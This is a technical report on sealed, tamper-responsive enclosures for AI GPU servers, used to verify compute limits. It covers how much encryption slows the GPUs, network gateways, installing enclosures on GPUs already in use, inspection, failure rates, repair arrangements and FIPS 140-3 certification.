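Better software can greatly reduce the slowdown. Programmers can record a sequence of commands in advance and send it to the GPU as one, which in an artificial test reduced the extra time per step from 141 percent to 4 percent. The software also normally copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. With unmodified software, Qwen3-8B, a small model, lost 34 to 39 percent of its speed. A patch that moves the copying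 to a separate worker thread reduced the loss to less than 1 percent for another model with up to 32 simultaneous requests, though the loss was still 6.5 percent for one combination of long prompts and long answers.

Asad and Grunseid also write that confidential mode doesn't raise energy use. This is true of the GPU's power draw, which fell from 687 to 543 watts in one of the unpatched tests because the GPU was often idle. But it also produced 39 percent fewer tokens per second, so each token took about 29 percent more energy. The slowdown would therefore raise the operator's electricity cost per token as well as the hardware cost.

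*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found the same pattern on the newer B300. Matrix multiplication, the bulk of a model's work, ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed, but data moved between the CPU and GPU at only 11 gigabytes per second instead of 55, and the GPU answered users' requests 13 to 27 percent more slowly. Changing one software setting recovered 57 percent of the loss in one type of workload. A patch similar to Asad and Grunseid's recovered up to 92 percent, but Yin and Wang lost access to the hardware before they could repeat that test.

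They also warn that faster GPUs lose proportionally more. The same software lost about 10 percent on Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 and about 26 percent on the much faster B300. A fixed delay has this effect because one extra millisecond reduces speed by 10 percent if a step normally takes nine milliseconds, and by 25 percent if it takes three. An enclosure that relies on confidential mode could therefore lose a larger share of its speed with each new GPU, unless Nvidia reduces the delay too.

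### Nvidia's figure of 98 percent

Nvidia advertises confidential computing at up to 98 percent of normal performance. The figure comes from a test it published in July 2026 in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Nvidia ran Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 server with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 2.0 to 7.5 percent with prompts of 1,024 tokens, and by 1.0 to 3.6 percent with prompts of 8,192.

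Only the best two of the 14 combinations reached 98 percent, and the average loss was 3.9 percent. Nvidia ran the comparison without an optional feature that can speed up communication between GPUs, so an operator who normally uses that feature might lose more. Nvidia's losses were much smaller than those Yin and Wang reported on the same type of GPU, probably because Nvidia's software already included fixes for the slow commands and copying.

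For the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia promises "near-native performance" across all 72 GPUs but gives no separate measurements. It adds that results depend on the workload, platform and configuration.

### Encrypting the links between GPUs

A model that is too big for one GPU has to send intermediate results over NVLink. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 11 to 18 percent, depending on how the GPUs transferred the data. How much this slows a model depends on how often the GPUs wait for one another.

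Confidential mode slowed MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, by about 3 percent on eight B200s when answers were 2,048 tokens long, and by 14 percent when they were 256 tokens long. The GPUs exchange most of their data while they process the prompt, so a longer answer spreads the delay over more tokens. With four GPUs instead of eight, the slowdown for long answers was 1.5 percent, and the four GPUs produced 94 percent as many tokens per second as all eight. An operator can therefore reduce the slowdown by using no more GPUs per model than necessary.

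Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data in every step. For a model with 41 billion parameters, a step on eight GPUs took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13 percent longer. A model of similar size that uses only some of its parameters for each token took 11 percent longer. The slowdown for the 41-billion-parameter model rose from 13 to 24 percent when it calculated with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

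If each training step takes 13 percent longer, an operator needs 13 percent more GPUs to do the same amount of training in the same time. At $30,000 per GPU, that costs $3,900 for every GPU in the original cluster, many times the $300 to $600 that developers might normally accept for all the added hardware.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, reported much worse results. Training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. They did not have an Nvidia driver that supported confidential training on several GPUs, so they imitated the encryption with their own programs, which ran on the GPUs. If *n* GPUs exchange data *k* times per training step, each GPU has to encrypt or decrypt and check data

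4·*k*·(*n* − 1)

times. GPT-2-XL needed 142 exchanges, which makes 1,704 operations per step on four GPUs. Combining the data into fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown, but training still took three times as long as without encryption.

Lee and colleagues checked their programs against a real H100 in confidential mode, but only for training on a single GPU. Their results are therefore little evidence about Blackwell, which has built-in support for NVLink encryption and was only 11 to 24 percent slower in Asad and Grunseid's tests. They are more relevant to a retrofit that adds encryption to Hopper GPUs in software. Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode to improve performance. For H100s, putting the wall around the whole server looks much better than encrypting the links between GPUs.

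| GPUs | Workload | Encrypted links | Measured loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Inference | CPU to GPU | 4–8% less throughput | Chrapek |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 requests, unmodified software | CPU to GPU | 34–39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1–32 requests, patched software | CPU to GPU | Under 1% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests | CPU to GPU, NVLink | 3% less throughput for long answers, 14% for short ones | Asad and Grunseid |
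| Eight B200s | Training, 41–43 billion parameters | CPU to GPU, NVLink | 11–13% more time, or 24% with 8-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server | Qwen 3.5, 4–256 requests | CPU to GPU, NVLink | 1.0–7.5% less throughput | Nvidia |

All of these tests used a single server, but leading models train on thousands of GPUs in many servers. Normally, a network card can read and write GPU memory directly. According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode blocks this on the B200, so data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. The encrypted path between CPU and GPU carries about 10 gigabytes per second, compared with up to 100 for a modern network card. Yin and Wang reached 34 to 40 gigabytes per second on a B300 by running several processes in parallel.

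This could slow training considerably. Suppose each training step takes two seconds of computation and each GPU has to send 5 gigabytes to other servers. At 100 gigabytes per second, sending the data takes 0.05 seconds. At 10 gigabytes per second, it takes 0.5 seconds, so the step would take 22 percent longer if the GPU couldn't compute while sending data. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers.

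### The network card as a gateway

If the wall surrounds a whole server or rack, only the traffic to the rest of the cluster needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting it in the NIC, which that traffic already passes through. A NIC with a guarantee processor could encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure and check where it goes. Modern NICs have the necessary encryption hardware. Operators can replace NICs without changing the GPUs, and Amazon already puts its own NICs in NVL72 systems.

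Before a job starts, the operator declares which machines will send data to one another. The guarantee processor in each machine reads this list and looks up the recipients' public keys, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority for permission. It then creates a random key for its outgoing data and sends the key to each approved recipient, encrypted so that only that recipient can read it. The NICs then encrypt the traffic with AES-GCM. Machines outside the list can't read the traffic, so a verifier could limit the number of GPUs in a training run without seeing the data.

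Each sender uses the same key for all its recipients, which saves work because AI jobs often send the same data to many machines. But it makes a break-in more serious, because an attacker who gets into one machine could read everything that its partners send with those keys and forge messages from those partners. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with a private key that the recipients don't have, to expose forgeries.

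Large cloud companies would have to change a lot, because they already have their own methods for setting up clusters and their own hardware for managing and encrypting the network. Amazon's network cards, for example, also keep customers' virtual machines apart, so a replacement would have to do that too. Petrie and Aarne think these changes are possible but costly. Some network switches also add up results from different GPUs as the data passes through, which they can't do if the data is encrypted. The operator would have to stop using this feature or put guarantee processors in the switches as well.

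A gateway for a whole rack also has to handle up to 14,400 gigabytes of traffic per second. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) lists two network links of 800 gigabits per second for each GPU, which makes 144 links for the rack. One device at the rack wall could hardly handle this much traffic, so it makes more sense to put a guarantee processor in each NIC inside the enclosure.

Checking the data could cause more delay than encrypting it. Traffic can continue at full speed if the guarantee processor only reads a copy from a buffer, but every message has to wait if the processor must approve it before the NIC sends it. Petrie and Aarne propose checking the authenticity of a random sample when the hardware can't keep up with all the traffic. Nobody appears to have published speed measurements for such a NIC in a training cluster.

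The NIC also can't monitor a job that stays inside one server or rack, because that traffic never reaches it. It is better suited to enforcing rules on large training runs than to checking a job on eight GPUs. Petrie and Aarne note that a NIC could read the GPUs' memory directly, but confidential mode currently blocks this. The enclosure must also close off or monitor every other exit, including storage and management cables, or the operator could send data around the gateway.

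### Power cables and leaking signals

Power cables don't slow the GPUs as long as the voltage inside stays steady. A filter or extra connector at the wall wastes a little electricity, according to

*P* = *I*²·*R*

where *I* is the current and *R* the added resistance. A DGX H100 that draws 10.2 kilowatts at 230 volts needs about 44 amps. If the filter adds a hundredth of an ohm, it wastes about 20 watts, or 0.2 percent of the server's power.

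Power cables can also reveal information, because a GPU's power consumption changes with its work. Petrie and Aarne suggest using this for verification, since power readings could help identify the type of workload and are hard to falsify without modifying the hardware. A flexHEG prototype already measures power at high resolution. The same readings leak information about a cloud customer's work, because the cloud company's staff can measure the cables outside the enclosure.

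Capacitors and filters can hide rapid changes in power. Nvidia already puts capacitors in its racks to smooth the steep swings in demand that AI workloads place on the power supply. But capacitors can't hide how much electricity the rack uses over an hour.

Network traffic leaks information in a similar way, because encryption hides the content of messages but not their size or timing. Sending data on a fixed schedule, as in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, would hide both if meaningless bits filled the gaps. This would barely slow traffic on a link with plenty of spare capacity, but it would delay a sudden burst of real data.

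### A performance budget for two designs

The table compares a board enclosure for each GPU in a B200 server with a single enclosure around a Vera Rubin NVL72. The board design has to use confidential mode because NVLink and the connection to the CPU cross the wall. The rack figures are for an operator that runs its own models and leaves confidential mode off. A cloud customer would probably still want it on to protect against the cloud company's software, and the slowdown from confidential mode would then have to be added to the rack's total.

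| Source of slowdown | Board enclosures, B200 server | Rack enclosure, Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| The wall itself | None (estimated) | None (estimated) |
| Encryption inside the server or rack, inference | 3% for long answers, 14% for short ones (measured) | None, because the links stay inside (estimated) |
| Encryption inside the server or rack, training | 10–12%, or 19% with 8-bit numbers (measured) | None, because the links stay inside (estimated) |
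| Encryption between servers or racks | Possibly large, because confidential mode blocks direct transfers (unknown) | Small if the NIC encrypts at full speed (unknown) |
| Checking device | Unknown | Unknown |
| Longer cables | Negligible (estimated) | Negligible (estimated) |
| Heat | None within the GPU's temperature limit (estimated) | None if the cooling water is cold enough (estimated) |

The training figures in the table are reductions in speed, which are smaller than the corresponding increases in time. If a step takes 13 percent longer, speed falls by about 12 percent. When there are several separate losses, the overall speed is the product of the fractions that each one leaves. If encryption leaves 88 percent of the speed and a checking device leaves 98 percent of that, the GPU runs at 0.88 × 0.98, or about 86 percent of its original speed.

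Board enclosures would therefore exceed the typical allowance of a 1 to 2 percent slowdown, even before counting the slowdowns that are still unknown. For inference with long answers, the total might stay within the 5 percent that Petrie and Aarne expect developers to accept under regulation. For training, the enclosures would need the high-level support that might justify a 20 percent slowdown.

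The rack enclosure has no known slowdown of that size, so its effect on performance depends mainly on the gateway. If the GPUs spend a tenth of each training step waiting for the network, a gateway that makes those transfers take 20 percent longer would lengthen the step by 2 percent. If they wait for a third of each step, a 6 percent increase in transfer time would have the same effect.

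## Installing enclosures on GPUs in use, and repairing what is inside

An operator with 10,000 H100s in use can't send them all back to the factory, so technicians would have to fit the enclosures in the data center. The enclosure for an HGX server with eight H100s consists of radio antennas inside the metal case, metal foam in the air openings, a battery, seals, and a network card that contains the guarantee processor. Nobody appears to have published a procedure for fitting the enclosure. It would have to include at least taking the server out of service, inspecting it, recording its identity, fitting the parts, linking them cryptographically to the GPUs, sealing the case, testing the server, and returning it to service.

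### Inspecting the server before sealing it

The operator's technicians first drain the server, letting current jobs finish but starting no new ones. This is harder during a large training run, because removing one server interrupts all the others. The operator would have to wait for a gap between runs or put a spare server in its place. An inspector from the verifier should be there before anyone opens the case. Otherwise the operator could put in a clean GPU for the inspection and use an altered one elsewhere.

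An enclosure preserves the server as it was when sealed, including any earlier tampering with its GPUs. New GPUs can go into enclosures at the server factory, which leaves little time for tampering, but the operator of an existing data center may have had its GPUs for years.

*SoK*, by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, reviews more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and compares two kinds of defence. In the first, which it calls security architecture, chips identify themselves with secret keys, check the signatures on their firmware, and encrypt and authenticate the data they exchange. The second, tamper detection, looks for physical changes, for example by comparing photographs or X-rays of a board with those of a board known to be good. The table applies this distinction to a GPU server.

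| Question | Keys, signatures and encryption | Inspection of the board |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU? | Strong evidence, if nobody has copied its key | Weak evidence, such as markings |
| Is it running firmware that Nvidia signed? | Strong evidence, if the chip is intact | None |
| Has someone added a part that reads or changes data? | None, but the part can't read or secretly change protected data | Good evidence, if the part differs visibly from the reference |
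| Has someone altered a power regulator or simple switch? | None | Good evidence, with the same condition |
| Has someone altered the die? | None | None, unless the inspector destroys it |

Harrison and colleagues recommend starting with security architecture, because it forces an attacker to go after the chips instead of the board. The features on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip, so the tools for altering a board are much cheaper. Most of the attacks in their review would have failed against a sound, carefully implemented design. Confirming that each chip is genuine is therefore enough against many adversaries, but they consider attacks on the chip itself realistic for a state.

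Inspectors also need a trustworthy reference. Comparing a server with an earlier photograph won't reveal alterations made before the photograph was taken. Nvidia could supply a reference board, or the verifier could buy boards from several unrelated sellers and compare them. Untampered boards still differ, because datasheets seldom specify a component's appearance precisely and allow considerable variation in size.

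Harrison and colleagues also found few measurements of how subtle an alteration can be or how reliably each method detects one. Researchers mostly test their methods on examples they chose themselves. A verifier therefore can't yet reliably estimate the chance that an inspector notices an altered board, an estimate it needs to decide how many boards to inspect.

Checking the die is even harder. Harack and colleagues add that there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding nothing wrong with one is little evidence that the next is sound. A verifier could destroy a random sample of GPUs and examine their circuits. If the operator had altered 2,048 of its 10,000 GPUs, a sample of 14 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one altered GPU. At $30,000 per GPU, the sample would cost $420,000, or 0.14 percent of the price of all the GPUs, plus the cost of the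 examination. But Harack and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could reconstruct the design of a leading chip this way.

After the inspection, the inspector records the serial numbers and each GPU's public key, which anyone can use to check the GPU's signatures. Technicians unplug the network cables so that no other machine can answer for the server. Each GPU then signs a random number the inspector has just chosen, to show that it has the matching secret key. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the manufacture of flexHEG devices publish its own table of the devices' keys, so that outsiders can look for discrepancies. The parties could do the same for the GPUs they seal. These steps would not reveal whether an operator had copied a GPU's secret key before the inspection, because the GPU would still sign correctly.

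### Fitting and sealing the enclosure

Before installation, the operator's security staff should take apart a few randomly chosen sets of enclosure parts, because the verifier could have hidden a listening device in them. The operator's technicians then fit the enclosure while inspectors watch. The most likely problems during fitting are ordinary accidents, such as a loose cable, a static discharge, or a piece of foam that blocks too much airflow.

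The same parts won't fit every server. HGX H100 cases differ between manufacturers. The NVL72 uses liquid-cooled trays, and the trays change again with Rubin. Each design needs its own foam or pipe fittings, antenna positions and sensor measurements. Petrie and Aarne think it would help to match standard dimensions, such as those of the open MGX rack standard that the NVL72 follows. The guarantee processor and its software would be easier to reuse across designs than the wall.

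Next, the team binds the enclosure to the GPUs. The guarantee processor generates a key pair and keeps the private key. It sends a new random number to each GPU, which returns a signed attestation report containing that number. The processor checks the eight reports and signs a list of the GPUs, its own public key and the seal numbers. The inspector and the operator also sign the list, and each keeps a copy. The verifier can then ask for new signatures at any time and compare them with the list.

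Only the wall and its seals can show that the guarantee processor and the GPUs have stayed in the same case. The signatures show only that they can communicate. Measuring how quickly the GPUs respond can't rule out that they have been separated, because each microsecond of unexplained delay could be due to another 150 metres of distance.

How easily an operator can detach the guarantee processor from the GPUs depends on where it is installed. It could read the GPU's memory from a spare PCIe slot, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might feed it false data, because the data passes through several other components first. A network card is harder to bypass while the enclosure is closed, because the GPUs need it to reach the rest of the cluster.

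Harack and colleagues suggest having the hardware answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, so that an operator would have very little time to alter it between answers. This works only if nobody has copied the keys, so they also suggest monitoring the supply chain and installing the hardware in front of inspectors.

The technicians should test the server before closing the case, while faults are still easy to fix. After closing the case, they run the server at loads from idle to full and record the normal sensor readings. The inspector and an operator's representative then apply the seals together. If the enclosure can destroy the GPUs, the destructive circuit should stay disconnected until the tests are over, and preferably for the first few months, when installation faults are most likely to cause false alarms. The sealed server goes back into service, and the verifier starts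 monitoring its "all OK" messages.

This procedure doesn't change the chip itself, so the verifier can't repair a flaw in the chip's circuits, and only Nvidia could sign firmware that works around one. The verifier also has to trust that nobody kept a copy of the GPU's identity key at the factory.

### The cost of enclosing 10,000 GPUs

The 10,000 GPUs are in 1,250 servers. The table shows the estimated cost of installing the enclosures, excluding the price of the parts. All the figures in the second column are assumptions.

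| Item | Assumption | Total | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Two technicians and two inspectors for 5 hours per server, at $100 an hour each | $2.5 million | $250 |
| Lost service | 36 hours per server, mostly for testing, at $2.50 per GPU-hour | $0.9 million | $90 |
| Damage | One GPU in 200, at $30,000 each | $1.5 million | $150 |
| Total | | $4.9 million | $490 |

Installation alone could use up most or all of the $300 to $600 per GPU that developers might normally accept for all the added hardware. If regulation raised that limit to 5 percent, or $1,500, about $1,000 would be left for the parts. The damage rate is the least certain assumption. If technicians damaged only one GPU in 1,000, the cost of installation would fall to $370 per GPU.

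Lost service may also cost less than the table shows. Epoch AI assumes 71 percent utilization in its model of data-center costs. If the GPUs would have been idle the other 29 percent of the time, the loss would be $64 per GPU instead of $90. Fitting enclosures to new servers at the factory would avoid this loss and much of the handling.

If ten teams each fitted one enclosure per working day, they would finish in 25 weeks. About 15 servers, or 1.2 percent of the total, would be out of service at a time. The operator could probably replace them with spares, as long as the teams did not all take their servers from the same training run.

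### How often the GPUs fail

Sealing a server makes it harder to repair. If each GPU has a probability *p* of failing within a year, the chance of at least one failure in an enclosure with *n* GPUs is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a failure rate of 5 percent, the chance that at least one GPU in an enclosure fails is 5 percent if it holds one GPU, 34 percent if it holds eight and 97.5 percent if it holds 72. Someone is therefore more likely to want to open a larger enclosure to make a repair.

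Published data suggest that 5 percent is reasonable. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). Meta blamed 148 of these stops on faulty GPUs and 72 on the GPUs' memory, which together amount to an annual failure rate of about 9 percent per GPU.

Newer figures from Meta are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, or 0.84 per server per year. Just under a third came from the GPUs or their memory. If each server has eight GPUs, the rate of these interruptions is about 3.3 percent per GPU per year. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits were once the leading cause of interruptions but fell to fourth, partly because Meta fixed specific problems and quickly isolated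 GPUs that misbehaved.

However, the same paper gives one failure every 18 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times as many per GPU as in the smaller job. If GPUs and their memory caused the same share of failures in both, their yearly failure rate would again be about 9 percent.

| Data | What it counts | Yearly rate per GPU | At least one among 8 GPUs | At least one among 72 GPUs |
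|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 run, 2024 | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 9% | 53% | 99.9% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 3.3% | 24% | 91% |
| 128 second-hand V100s | Hardware failures | 6.25% | 40% | 99% |
| A cluster of 3,000 GPUs | All failures | 5.2% | 35% | 98% |

The V100 figures come from *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which describes a year of running old GPUs. The figures for the 3,000-GPU cluster come from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which reports a peak of 56.6 hours between failures, so the cluster's failure rate may often have been higher than the table shows.

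### How many failures require opening the server

Most of these figures count interruptions, and many interruptions don't require a repair. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could resolve 73 percent of failures. This range is too wide for an enclosure designer to estimate the number of repairs from the number of interruptions alone.

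Other faults need a reset or reboot but no new parts. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. An error in the small processor that manages the GPU required a reboot of the whole server, and one such recovery took 23 hours. The GPUs can also replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one, and staff replace a GPU if this repeatedly fails. An enclosure should therefore let the operator reset and restart the server remotely. Otherwise, staff might open the enclosure for a fault that needs only a reboot.

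Newer GPUs may have more of these recoverable faults. *Leto* cites a finding that H100s with 96 gigabytes of memory had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as A100s with 40 gigabytes. But newer hardware is better at confining an error to one program, so the operator can more often restart the program without touching the server.

Operators also remove servers that may not be broken. The excluded servers described in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) include some that were only slow and some that staff removed as a precaution. The most useful figure would be how often technicians replace parts. Meta tracks a separate hardware-swap rate for its Nvidia GPUs, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), so a designer could ask large operators for theirs.

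Parts other than GPUs also break. In Salpekar and colleagues' data, devices on the PCIe links caused 18 percent of interruptions, while network switches, network cables and solid-state drives together caused almost 10 percent. If half of the 0.84 yearly interruptions per server required someone to open the case, the operator with 1,250 servers would have about 500 openings a year, or two every working day. Over five years, technicians would open servers twice as often for repairs as for installing the enclosures. Every repair gives someone a chance to slip in an altered part, so lax repairs would undo even a careful installation.

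### Repairing a sealed server

Google's repair process shows why sealing servers makes repairs harder. According to *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), each machine has more than 100 parts that a technician can replace. After a failure, automatic tests run for many hours, software suggests which part is at fault, and a technician tries a repair before the tests start again. Many faults disappear when the technician unplugs one part and plugs it back in, but some need several rounds of repair and testing. Unplugging a part takes little effort in an ordinary server, but in a sealed one each round could require new seals and another visit from an inspector.

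Better diagnosis would therefore save more time on sealed servers than on ordinary ones. Wen and colleagues built a model that identifies faulty components with over 95 percent precision and recall, so it raises few false alarms and misses few faults. It reduced downtime on Google's GPU machines by 18.3 percent. But the model relies on sensor readings and error messages, and confidential mode limits what the server's management controller can report. An enclosure's designer would have to decide which diagnostic data can leave the enclosure without exposing the operator's work.

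Before anyone opens the case, the server has to erase its keys and any model weights, and the enclosure has to switch off its tamper response. The order to do so should require signatures from both the operator and the verifier. This makes the signing keys a target, because anyone with both could open the enclosure without setting off an alarm. After the repair, the team has to inspect the new part, record its identity, bind it to the enclosure, and seal and test the server again. The inspector also has to account for the old part, because a GPU that the operator reports as broken may still work, or someone may repair it later and use it outside the enclosure.

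The simplest arrangement is witnessed repair, in which an inspector watches the operator's technician. Suppose that each of the 500 yearly repairs takes two inspectors five hours at $100 an hour. If the inspectors visit once a week, a broken server waits 3.5 days on average, and their time and the lost service together cost about $1.3 million a year, or $134 per GPU. Four full-time inspectors on site might cost $800,000 a year. If they cut the wait to 12 hours, the total, including lost service, would be about $92 per GPU. Resident inspectors would be cheaper for a cluster of this size, though a small data center would do better with visits.

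Another possibility is to put spare GPUs inside the enclosure and leave broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain extra memory to replace parts that wear out. They think it would be simpler in an NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in the grids of Google's AI chips, where one failed device disrupts the routes between others.

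If an operator needs only 64 of the 72 GPUs in a rack, and the annual failure rate is 5 percent, there is a 99 percent chance that at least 64 will still work after one year and a 73 percent chance after two. The rack could then stay closed until a yearly inspection, but it would also need duplicate pumps, switches and power supplies in case any of those failed.

Keeping eight spares for every 64 GPUs means buying 12.5 percent more GPUs, but operators would need some of those spares even without enclosures. Cui and colleagues projected that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cope with GPU failures, and *DumpsterCluster* used 10 percent. However, a spare sealed in one rack can't replace a broken GPU in another, as an ordinary operator's spare can.

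Spares make less sense in an eight-GPU server. Holding back one GPU would give up an eighth of the server's computing power, and about 6 percent of servers would still lose two or more GPUs within a year.

The third arrangement is to replace the whole sealed unit. A technician swaps the broken server for a sealed spare and sends it to a workshop that the operator and verifier run together. Nobody has to open an enclosure in the data center, and the operator loses only an hour or two of service. If repairs take two weeks, about 19 servers will be in the workshop at a time, so the operator would need around 30 spares to avoid running out. The GPUs in those spares would cost $7.2 million, or $144 per year for each GPU in the cluster if the spares last five years. Inspectors' time would add about $50, and transport would cost extra. The broken server has to stay sealed in transit, so its battery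 must last for the journey.

| Method | Rough yearly cost per GPU | Main drawback | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed repair | $92–134 | Staff open about 500 servers a year in the data center | Servers at a site that accepts inspectors |
| Spares inside the enclosure | Up to $750, less any spare capacity the operator already needs | Other parts can still fail | Racks, with a yearly opening |
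| Replacing the whole unit | About $194, plus transport | Needs many spare servers and a shared workshop | Single boards, or servers at sites that refuse resident inspectors |

A domestic regulator could use a cheaper form of witnessed repair. The operator's technicians would report each repair in advance, film it and apply new seals themselves, and inspectors would later check a random sample. This would not be enough between rival states, because the operator would control both the repair and the recording.

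### Warranties and outside technicians

Before opening the first server, the operator needs written agreement from Nvidia and the server's manufacturer on whether the added parts affect the warranty and who may make repairs. Losing the warranty could cost more than the installation. At $30,000 per GPU and a failure rate of 5 percent a year, replacing every failed GPU would cost $1,500 per year for each GPU in the cluster, about three times the one-time cost of installation. The cost would be lower if resets or repairs fixed many of the failures.

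Manufacturers also have a growing reason to be careful about accepting claims. Nvidia's warranty claims rose from 0.17 percent of product sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90 percent in the fourth, according to Warranty Week (2026). This ratio compares claims on products sold earlier with current sales, so it isn't a failure rate. If a GPU in a retrofitted server overheats, the manufacturer could reasonably ask whether the foam caused it, so the operator should keep temperature records from before and after the retrofit.

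Some repairs also need the manufacturer's staff. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5 percent of hardware in its AI clusters fails each month, and that many of the failures require repair by the vendor. The vendor's technicians would have to work under the same supervision as the operator's. If the manufacturer wants a failed GPU back, the verifier has to follow it to the factory and remove its key from the list of sealed GPUs. The operator may refuse to return a failed drive that still holds its data, and would have to agree with the manufacturer to destroy it instead.

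## Testing an enclosure, and what has been built so far

Before sealing 1,250 servers, the operator and the verifier would both want evidence that the enclosure works. Governments certify small devices that guard cryptographic keys, but nobody appears to have obtained such a certificate for a GPU enclosure, and developers have published very few test results.

### How governments certify physical security

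FIPS 140-3 is the standard that the United States and Canada use for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. A manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test its product. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate at one of four levels.

| Level | Physical protection that a hardware module needs | Rough equivalent for a GPU server |
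|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parts of normal production quality | An ordinary case |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, or locks that are hard to pick | A sealed case |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens a door or cover | A sealed case with sensors on the lid |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module that detect penetration from any direction and erase the keys at once, with or without outside power | A mesh or radio system with a battery |

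Level 4 modules must also protect themselves if the temperature or voltage leaves its normal range. The standard covers other areas too, such as software and user authentication, and a module's overall level is its lowest level in any area.

### Which products have reached Level 4

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. IBM's devices are cards that plug into a server, such as the 4770 in NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023). Private Machines makes a stand-alone enclosure, the ENFORCER R1, which erases its keys as soon as it detects tampering.

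These certificates were all issued under an older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, and have reached their expiry dates. The R1's date was 23 May 2026, according to *ENFORCER R1* (2021) on Sec-certs, a site that collects certification records. The IBM 4770's certificate ran until 21 September 2026, when FIPS 140-2 expired. NIST's *Certificate #3164* shows that an earlier IBM card, the 4767, was already on the agency's historical list. US agencies can no longer rely on an expired certificate for new purchases, though its expiry doesn't make the device easier to open.

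Private Machines has submitted a successor, the ENFORCER R2, for certification under FIPS 140-3. It was awaiting review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025). CyberSecTools' directory entry, *Private Machines Inc*, describes the R2 as "engineered to meet" Level 4, which is a design goal rather than a certificate. It is unclear whether the R2 has since passed, or whether any IBM card holds Level 4 under the new standard, so a buyer in December 2026 would have to check NIST's list of active certificates rather than rely on the 2025 count.

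### Why the certificate does not carry over to a GPU server

The ENFORCER is the closest precedent for a GPU enclosure. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* advertises one model, the SRX1, as the first Level 4 server suitable for cloud computing. The version names on the R1's certificate match those of small Supermicro server boards, whose processors use about 100 watts or less. This suggests that a tamper-responsive enclosure can hold an ordinary computer as well as a purpose-built card. But a DGX H100 uses up to 10.2 kilowatts, about 100 times as much, and needs large air openings at both ends, which the sensors would also have to cover at Level 4.

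A certificate also applies only to the exact product the laboratory tested. The IBM 4770's certificate lists ten hardware part numbers and the permitted firmware. According to sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*, a module no longer counts as validated if someone installs components outside the tested scope. Each GPU server design would therefore need its own certificate.

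A certified GPU enclosure might still not do what a treaty requires. Level 4 requires a module to erase its keys but not to disable a processor, and erasing the keys wouldn't stop an existing Nvidia GPU. The laboratory also doesn't count false alarms over months of use.

A certificate also doesn't show what resources an attack would take, because the laboratory only passes or fails the module against a list of requirements. Common Criteria, another international certification scheme, is more useful here because its laboratories can rate an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and number of samples it takes. A verifier needs similar figures to judge whether an operator has the resources to alter thousands of GPUs.

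A strong enclosure also doesn't protect against flaws in the software. Petrie and Aarne write that no publicly known attack has broken the current Level 4 devices, although one did break an older IBM coprocessor. In 2001, researchers at the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM 4758 through a flaw in its software interface, without opening the enclosure.

FIPS 140-3 is better suited to the guarantee processor, which is small, uses little power and protects keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar certification process for it. The verifier would still need a separate test of the wall around the server.

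### Work on GPU enclosures

TamperSec, founded by Jonathan Happel, is the company working most directly on the problem. It develops enclosures for AI hardware to protect model weights and stop operators from disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. According to a recruitment notice, the product prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. An enclosure would presumably do this by keeping tools away from the chip, since its sensors couldn't detect such small changes directly.

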